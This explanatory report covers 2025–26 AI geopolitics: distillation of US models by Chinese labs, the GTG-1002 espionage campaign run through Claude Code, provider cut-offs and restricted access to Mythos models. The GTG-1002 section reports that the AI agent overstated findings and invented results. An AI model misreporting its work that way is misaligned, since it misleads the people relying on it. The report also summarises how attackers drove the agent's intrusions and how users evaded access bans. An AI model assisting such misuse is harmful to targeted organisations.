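Google had described the same practice eleven days earlier, but the attempts it had disrupted came from private companies and researchers around the world. In one case it identified more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google recognised the attempt in real time and said it had protected the model's internal reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group didn't blame the copying on any government or single out China. Many companies therefore seem tempted to use distillation, and the Chinese cases may stand out partly because American developers have looked hardest for them.

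On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent memorandum NSTM-4 to government departments (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate campaigns to distil American frontier models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Asia Times).

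The memorandum had little immediate force. The administration promised to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. A bill in the House of Representatives would go further. It would require official assessments of copying campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill the day before the memorandum came out. The State Department also sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the subject with foreign governments. TechRadar says the cable mentioned all three companies from Anthropic's February account.

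### Replies from China and later accusations

None of the three companies had answered Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed reported on them in February. The Chinese embassy in Washington did respond to the White House, calling its claim "pure slander" and saying that Beijing attached great importance to protecting intellectual property, according to PC Gamer. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that by September Beijing was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. In these statements, the Chinese government denied wrongdoing in general terms and did not address the specific accounts or employees that Anthropic said it had identified, though a detailed answer would be difficult because Anthropic chose not to publish its evidence.

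The accusations grew after February. Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. That is more than the three earlier campaigns combined, and the activity came after Anthropic announced tighter defences. Better detection may account for some of the increase.

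In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The six were the three that Anthropic had named, plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed it, but the government could benefit without having ordered anything, because its agencies can use the resulting models, some of which are open-weight.

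In the same month, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven China-based developers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two newer ways of getting answers. Some developers bought transcripts from resellers, which often save customers' conversations without telling them. Others secretly passed their own users' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

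Copying through bought transcripts is especially hard for a provider to detect, because the person who typed the questions may be an ordinary programmer who doesn't know that a developer will train on the answers. The requests weren't designed for copying, so they don't show the patterns that copying usually produces.

### How much of Chinese progress this explains

CyberScoop quotes the three agencies as writing that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. That is a far stronger claim than saying the companies have distilled a lot. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the public disclosures don't measure how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector. They give the numbers of accounts, exchanges and tokens, which describe what the copiers collected but not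 how much it improved their models.

Token counts can make the effect of distillation look larger or smaller than it is. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so 32 billion distilled tokens would be well under 1% of the total. But DeepSeek's R1 experiment suggests that fewer than a million well-chosen examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning if the model is already competent. To measure the effect properly, someone would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the American models' answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

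The accusers also have interests in the outcome. Anthropic has long supported limits on selling advanced chips to China, and DeepSeek's success with relatively little computing power had led many people to ask whether those limits worked. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the February findings to argue for the limits. Anthropic said that if Chinese developers depend on copying, their progress doesn't show that they can manage without advanced chips, and that copying at scale needs such chips too. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai also noted the link between Anthropic's accusations and its case for export controls. Anthropic's interest is a reason to want outside confirmation of the larger claim, though it doesn't make the findings false.

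American developers can also be accused of inconsistency. Computer Weekly notes that many people have accused the same companies of training on other people's work without permission, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had used. Fortune (2026) asks where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Using false identities and stolen payment cards is clearly fraud, whatever one thinks of training on a model's answers.

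The evidence best supports a middle position, close to Just Security's, that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers catch up faster in coding and tool use, the abilities Anthropic saw them pursue. It is much less likely to explain how they trained their underlying models or got large groups of chips to work together. The public evidence does not give governments a usable estimate of how far behind China would fall without access to American models.

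### GTG-1002

An intelligence service has less need to copy a model if it can use one. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a Chinese group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November, calling the group GTG-1002.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which people chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the model did most of the work in between, such as mapping networks and looking for flaws. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Extracting a database took two to six hours of the model's time and five to twenty minutes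 of a person's. At its peak, the system made several requests a second, faster than a human team could have typed them.

The model mainly saved labour by letting the group run many intrusions in parallel with only a few people supervising. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and Anthropic found few new attack methods.

The results were modest. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions, and the model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results. Its output included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved.

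#### How good the evidence is

The most quoted figure, that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work, is less precise than it looks. Anthropic based it on the pace and number of requests and on patterns of activity, but didn't explain what counts as a unit of work. Doing most of the steps also doesn't make a program mostly responsible for a break-in, since an ordinary scanning program performs nearly all the steps of a scan. The times in the two examples are more informative because it is clear what they measure.

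When the report appeared, several security researchers complained that it contained none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that would let other defenders look for the same group in their own records. Some also doubted that the attackers could have got so much more out of the model than professional security testers did. Anthropic did not name the victims, whom it had reason to protect, but it also gave no grounds for attributing the group to the Chinese state, so the attribution rests on its word. Anthropic's September 2026 report called the operation a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, which is more cautious than the original wording.

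Later cases make the basic account of GTG-1002 more believable, because the group's way of working no longer looks exceptional. Google reported in February 2026 that state-backed groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia were using Gemini to research targets, write phishing messages and fix code, although Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen none of them achieve a breakthrough ability. In September Anthropic described a suspected Russian espionage group that used Claude throughout an operation against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group stole designs for a drone's vision system and used AI to sort hundreds of gigabytes of data. Anthropic published technical traces of this operation, and Microsoft had independently described one of the group's methods in July. The GTG-1002 account still lacks that kind of outside support.

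### Why providers check identities, and who pays for it

In both copying and espionage, individual requests often look innocent. A request to analyse data could come from a student, and a request to test a password system could come from the company that owns it. Anthropic's February figures work out to about 700 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer might reach in a few weeks. The provider therefore has to find out who is behind an account and compare it with thousands of others for shared payment methods, network addresses and timing.

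After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers had most often used those routes to set up false accounts. It also built systems to detect coordinated activity and began sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. Some providers also alter answers to make them less useful for copying.

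These checks are hardest on people who can't easily prove who they are. A start-up in Nairobi may have no credit history that an American company recognises. A university in Dhaka may route all its students through one network address, so their traffic might look like a reseller's. A security researcher abroad needs to ask about attacks to defend against them. An intelligence service can buy or steal an identity to pass an identity check, while honest applicants have only their own documents.

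Even good monitoring will also flag innocent users. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and its system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 honest ones, so about four out of five flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. A provider can reduce that number by reviewing accounts individually, but the review takes staff time and the customer may be without service until it ends.

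Monitoring also requires the provider to keep records. Anthropic argued in September that to offer safe access to models with advanced biological abilities, providers would need information about the user's institution and would have to retain at least some data. For a foreign ministry or a hospital, that means a US company holds more of its sensitive conversations for longer. Some customers negotiate contracts under which the provider stores nothing, and Anthropic listed abuse of these contracts as one way state-linked researchers avoid its controls. Honest customers may therefore find these contracts harder to get.

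Excluding users is the simplest response, and it has had mixed results. Anthropic already refused to serve China when the February campaigns took place, so a ban alone didn't prevent copying. Withholding a model from the public seems to work better. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was publicly available. It may have missed some, but the finding gives developers a reason to limit their strongest models to a short list of approved customers.

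A country-wide ban also excludes many people the provider has no reason to fear. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A chemist at such an institution can stop using Claude or go through a reseller. The reseller may save her unpublished work and sell it to a company that trains models.

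## When companies cut off countries and customers

Anthropic itself decided not to serve China, and any provider can make a similar decision. Providers have cut off whole countries, companies with certain owners, and individual customers, with anywhere from months of notice to none. Some of the clearest cases involve Microsoft's email and cloud storage, which give a supplier much the same power over its customers as a hosted model does.

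### OpenAI's block on China

OpenAI did not offer its services in mainland China, but many developers there used its API anyway. In late June 2024, it told them by email that it would start blocking traffic from unsupported places on 9 July. Start-ups that had built products on GPT models had to find another supplier, and Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered them free usage or help with moving. Some businesses could still use GPT through Microsoft, which kept selling OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers from data centres outside the mainland.

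Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) says the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models. That is plausible, but the Chinese government also keeps foreign chatbots out, so local developers would have had a protected market anyway.

### Anthropic's ownership test

A block based on location doesn't stop a Chinese company from opening an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic tried to close that route in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation whose ownership subjects it to control from a region where Anthropic doesn't sell its products, wherever the organisation operates. This includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies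 to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and also mentioned distillation.

Anthropic's rule covers control as well as ownership of more than 50%. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a French company doesn't meet the ownership threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it if the Chinese side controlled it. Indirect ownership is harder to work out. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 80% of a Singapore holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm in Malaysia. Multiplying the shares gives 48%, just under the threshold, but the Shenzhen company controls the software firm through the holding company, so the wording on control would probably cover it. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for counting shares through such a chain.

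The coding tool Trae is a simpler example. Trae is based in Singapore, but its owner, ByteDance, has its headquarters in Beijing, so Anthropic's rule covers it. The rule took effect immediately, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, and also applies to customers who buy Claude through a cloud company. Even so, Trae's international version seems to have kept Claude for two months. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) describes an email of 4 November in which Trae told users that it was removing Claude. Tencent's coding tool also dropped Claude.

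A programmer in Brazil with no connection to China would also have lost access to Claude in Trae, though she could still have bought it directly from Anthropic. Trae still offered two other American models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic says it is the only frontier developer that refuses to serve Chinese-controlled companies incorporated outside China.

Many of the companies Anthropic meant to exclude found ways around the rule. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* summarises a Financial Times investigation into their methods. The payments company Ant gave staff corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity. ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions, which they used through virtual private networks that hid their location. Other companies gained access through foreign subsidiaries and Microsoft's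 cloud. These methods reportedly broke no US or Chinese laws, but they did violate Anthropic's terms.

Anthropic responded by monitoring its users more closely. It checked signs such as the time zone on a user's computer, and began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves. Claude Code also reportedly contained hidden code that could flag users in China or with links to a Chinese lab. An Anthropic employee described the code as an experiment to counter account abuse. The checks led Alibaba to distrust Claude, and it banned its own staff from using Claude Code, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*.

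### OpenAI and Cursor

The most closely watched cut-off of 2026 was OpenAI's plan to stop supplying its models to another American company, Cursor, whose popular coding tool lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to cancel and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date.

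OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the reason. OpenAI wrote that Twitter had broken its contract after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. These grounds are specific, but OpenAI also had other reasons to dislike the new owner. xAI's Grok models compete with OpenAI's, and Musk had sued OpenAI for $150 billion in a case he lost in May.

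The 76 days between notice and shutoff were the most the contract allowed. Until the shutoff, Cursor's users would keep the models they already had, but OpenAI said it would not supply new ones, including its forthcoming Astra. Afterward, they could still enter their own OpenAI key and pay OpenAI separately. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would have worked for chat and agent tasks, but not for autocomplete or background agents. Users who relied on those features would have had to switch to another developer's model or install OpenAI's coding extension.

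The shutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers all the GPT-6 models, including Astra. OpenAI said that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible, and that it added stronger protections over how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their answers. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

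OpenAI did not explain why it could trust SpaceX in December but not in August. TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX hoped to rent it data centres. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that nothing confirms either theory. The notice put pressure on SpaceX, and OpenAI got tighter terms without carrying out its threat.

### Microsoft's cut-offs

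A provider can cut off a customer within days when it thinks sanctions apply, as Microsoft did in India. On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49%. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara. Staff lost Outlook email and Teams, which they used for messages and meetings, and the company turned to an Indian email provider. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences in full, that Microsoft had given no notice, and that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored service on 30 July.

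A company that runs one of India's largest refineries lost Microsoft services for about eight days. Microsoft, a US supplier, had disconnected it because of EU sanctions, without any order from the Indian government. The lawsuit may have sped up the restoration of service, but the court never had to decide whether Microsoft had been entitled to cut it off.

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It acted under its own terms, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and not because of sanctions. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft commissioned an outside review before announcing the cutoff, and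 it kept its other contracts with the ministry.

Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records for the review and had not looked at the customer's data. A provider can apparently learn enough from accounts and correspondence to act against an intelligence agency. But the unit probably lost little because, according to the Guardian, it had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

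The third case is disputed. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Many European politicians took this as proof that Washington could cut off an international court. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official.

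These accounts agree that Khan lost his Microsoft account and that the court as a whole kept its service. It remains unclear who disconnected him, and whether the court agreed to it or felt it had no choice. The case is therefore good evidence that US sanctions can reach one person's email at a foreign institution, but poor evidence that Microsoft shut down the institution. The court took the risk seriously enough to plan a move to OpenDesk, a German open-source alternative to Microsoft's office software.

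### What the contracts allow

A customer who loses access has few rights under a standard contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. Anthropic can also end it immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. A reasonable belief is enough even if it is mistaken, so the customer bears much of the risk that Anthropic reads the law too cautiously.

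Anthropic can suspend service even more easily. It can suspend all or part of the service if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken its rules on use or supported regions, that there is a risk to the service, or that the law prohibits it. It can also do so if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if a supplier it needs cuts it off, which matters because Anthropic rents most of its computing. Anthropic doesn't have to give a minimum period of notice, and promises only reasonable efforts to tell the customer in writing and to restore access once the cause has gone.

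Customers have limited remedies against Anthropic, which accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. For most other claims, a customer can recover at most the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or the cost of a substitute. On such a claim, a company that pays $10,000 a month could recover no more than $120,000, even if its main product had stopped working.

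Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK sign with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, and take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin. Dublin is a more convenient place for the Portuguese water company to bring a dispute, but the company has no stronger claim to service, because the same grounds for suspension apply.

Amazon's and Google's standard cloud agreements are similar, letting the provider end a contract without cause on 30 days' notice and act at once where the law requires it. Amazon's wording also covers requests from government bodies, which could include a request that the customer's lawyers would call unenforceable. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Cursor got a notice period of two and a half months, but its contract also contained the clause that let OpenAI leave.

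European law does little to protect customers when a provider cuts them off. EU rules make it easier to switch cloud providers, but Constantin points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that they only protect customers who choose to leave.

In April 2025 Microsoft went further than its competitors' standard terms by promising to fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. It also said it would write that promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. The promise is worth having, but it does not commit Microsoft to keep the service running if the court refuses to block the order, and it does not cover customers outside Europe.

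### What holds providers back

Lost revenue is the most obvious restraint on cutting off a country. The Decoder puts the likely cost of Anthropic's ownership rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said it was several hundred million. TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions* quotes him as adding, "No one told us to do that." Two days before publishing the rule, Anthropic had announced annualized revenue of more than $5 billion, so a loss of $300 million would have been about 6%. That is a significant loss, but a fast-growing company could absorb it within months. A ban on customers in Europe or Japan would be much harder to absorb, which suggests that this restraint protects rich markets better than small ones.

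Investors care about foreign customers too. After the US government's June 2026 order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) argued that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models. Developers and cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars expecting to sell access widely, and businesses will be slower to build on a service they might lose.

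Concern for its reputation can push a provider to keep a customer or to cut one off. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026) reports that Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, answered OpenAI's notice by saying that his company had trusted OpenAI "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". Other companies that build products on OpenAI's models could take that as a warning. Microsoft, by contrast, damaged its reputation by continuing to serve a customer, when its own employees protested its work for the Israeli military.

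When customers can switch providers, a cut-off does less harm and the provider has less reason to make one. Truell said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, so OpenAI had less leverage than the headlines implied. The Information describes a start-up founder in Beijing who suddenly lost Claude Code and was using OpenAI's Codex by the end of the weekend, even though OpenAI doesn't allow customers in China either. Customers can also switch to models that no American company controls, which is why Fortune (2026) expected the June order to help open-weight models, including Chinese ones.

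Switching suppliers takes much longer when the current one also holds the customer's records. A programmer can select a different model from a menu, but Nayara's staff had years of messages and files in Microsoft's systems. Switching AI services may also become slower as companies build agents around one developer's tools and store their working data with it.

A provider can also limit a customer's access without cutting it off. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026 but withheld it from Cursor until the December agreement, while still selling Cursor its older models. For those three months, Cursor's users had a working service without OpenAI's best model, and OpenAI lost much less revenue than it would have by closing the account.

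## Who gets the strongest models first

OpenAI kept Astra from Cursor because it distrusted Cursor's new owner. Since April 2026, developers have also limited some of their strongest models to a chosen list of organisations, usually because of the risk of hacking. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders, so releasing it to everybody at once gives neither side an advantage. A list gives defenders a head start, but somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic drew up the best-known list itself, and within a few months the US government was involved in such lists too.

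### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme through which the company would share the model, explains why. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

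These are a developer's claims about its own product, but outsiders can check some of them because the maintainers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg had already repaired the flaws in their software. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code that lets it prove later what it had found without helping attackers now.

Eleven outside organisations, all American, joined at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those rates, a scan that read 10 million tokens of code and wrote 1 million tokens of analysis would cost $375. Many organisations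 could afford that, so the need for admission limited access far more than price did.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the April model Mythos 5, but Anthropic's pages show it was Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 came out in June, alongside Fable 5, a version for the general public that has more safeguards.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet its security requirements, and a successful attack on the code of each could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That favours companies whose software is used in many countries. Portugal has about 10 million people, so a water company there would look small by this measure,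 although the maker of its control software might not.

Many more organisations wanted Mythos Preview than received it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of lobbying for access and reports that more than 200 companies and governments had it after the expansion. Anthropic's announcement didn't name the new partners or their countries. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* lists Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, as reported participants, but gives little evidence.

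ENISA's place on the list did not guarantee it access. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A week later, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos still had Mythos Preview, while ENISA had lost access. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that the agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic. Euronews put the delay at three months in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

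The government lifted its controls on 30 June, 72 days before those reports, so the order accounts for only a small part of the wait. It is unclear how much of the rest was due to Anthropic's security requirements, the EU's procedures or continuing caution in Washington.

### How the US government came to influence the list

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced the expansion. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but put it off, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

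The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect US government systems. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

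A developer that finishes a covered model on 1 March might give it to the government that day, to trusted partners on 31 March and to the public later. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. It directs officials to help critical infrastructure operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access where appropriate. It makes no provision for allied governments or foreign companies.

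Developers do not have to take part, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licences. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) nevertheless describes "significant institutional architecture" behind the voluntary form. A stronger reason to doubt that the system is voluntary came ten days after the order, when the government used export controls against Anthropic. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer argues that the threat of sudden controls now makes it risky for a developer to stay out. But taking part did not guarantee safety either, since Anthropic had given officials a preview of its model and worked with them on the risks before the controls were imposed.

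OpenAI was the next developer the government influenced. According to press reports from 25 June, summarised by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations while officials examined security concerns. OpenAI released the model that month to partners whose names it shared with the government. This gave officials less control than choosing the partners themselves, but a company that knows officials will read the list of partners has a reason to leave off names they might object to. On 26 June the government also authorised Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a limited set of vetted users.

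The administration finished its detailed framework for testing models in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) lists questions outsiders still could not answer in mid-October, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies competing for places in a trusted partner programme without understanding how it works. A foreign company that is turned away may therefore not know whether the developer or the government rejected it, which would make the decision hard to challenge.

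Later models have also come out in stages. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations before opening it to paying ChatGPT users, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to its full hacking abilities. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, also with restricted access at first. While the framework stays secret, it is hard to say how much officials influenced who got early access to either model.

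Government involvement has since spread beyond customer lists. On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a separate White House accord on AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of the month. The reported commitments cover the companies' own controls and give foreign customers no right to access.

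### Foreign access by December 2026

By December several allied institutions had access to restricted American models or partnerships with their developers, though public accounts don't always specify the model.

| Outside user | Developer | Access | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Anthropic | Mythos 5, in testing in September | The New Indian Express |
| Glasswing partners in more than 15 countries | Anthropic | Mythos Preview; moving in October to a programme that includes Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic |
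| NATO's core institutions | OpenAI | Advanced cybersecurity models | Yeni Şafak |
| ENISA and the French, German and Polish cybersecurity agencies | OpenAI | Partnerships, models not named | Yeni Şafak |
| Ukraine | OpenAI | Tools for defending civilian infrastructure, models not named | Yeni Şafak |

NATO seems to be a regular user. It has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. That is far more than a small trial would need, even though the total includes text the models read as well as text they wrote, and a model checking a large program may read the same code many times.

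Anthropic has also made it easier to apply. In August it widened access to Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities through other companies' security products and a larger verification programme, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). A company abroad might therefore benefit from Mythos through a security supplier's product without having an account for the model. Organisations in the verification programme face fewer blocked requests, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the programme with a version that has three levels of access, each of which includes its most capable models. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and existing Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access.

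All the foreign users named in these reports are in Europe or South Korea, or belong to NATO. None is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Even Europeans worry that their access won't last. Krone's *KI als Kriegswaffe?* reports that Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told a German government summit that the next generation of American and Chinese models would not reach Europe because governments would treat AI as a weapon. Mensch sells a European alternative, so he benefits from that fear. The evidence so far suggests that access is delayed and selective, since ENISA and NATO did get it, but ENISA's three-month delay shows how quickly an ally can fall behind.

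### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government was fighting Anthropic over the terms of its own access while gaining influence over other people's. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and built Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that current models are too unreliable for such weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contractors to accept all lawful uses.

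In March 2026, after the talks failed, the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results so far conflict.

In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. The law used for that designation concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and Lin found no reasonable basis for believing that Anthropic would do so. She also found that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

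On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The law behind this designation is broader and covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a technology works. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might change it to block tasks the Pentagon considers authorised. He accepted that the company's intentions might be noble, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, though some reports wrongly name her as the majority's author. She argued that the law did not cover a contractor that was honest about its restrictions and enforced them openly.

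Evidence of actual disruption was limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of the model, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and past refusals that it had since fixed.

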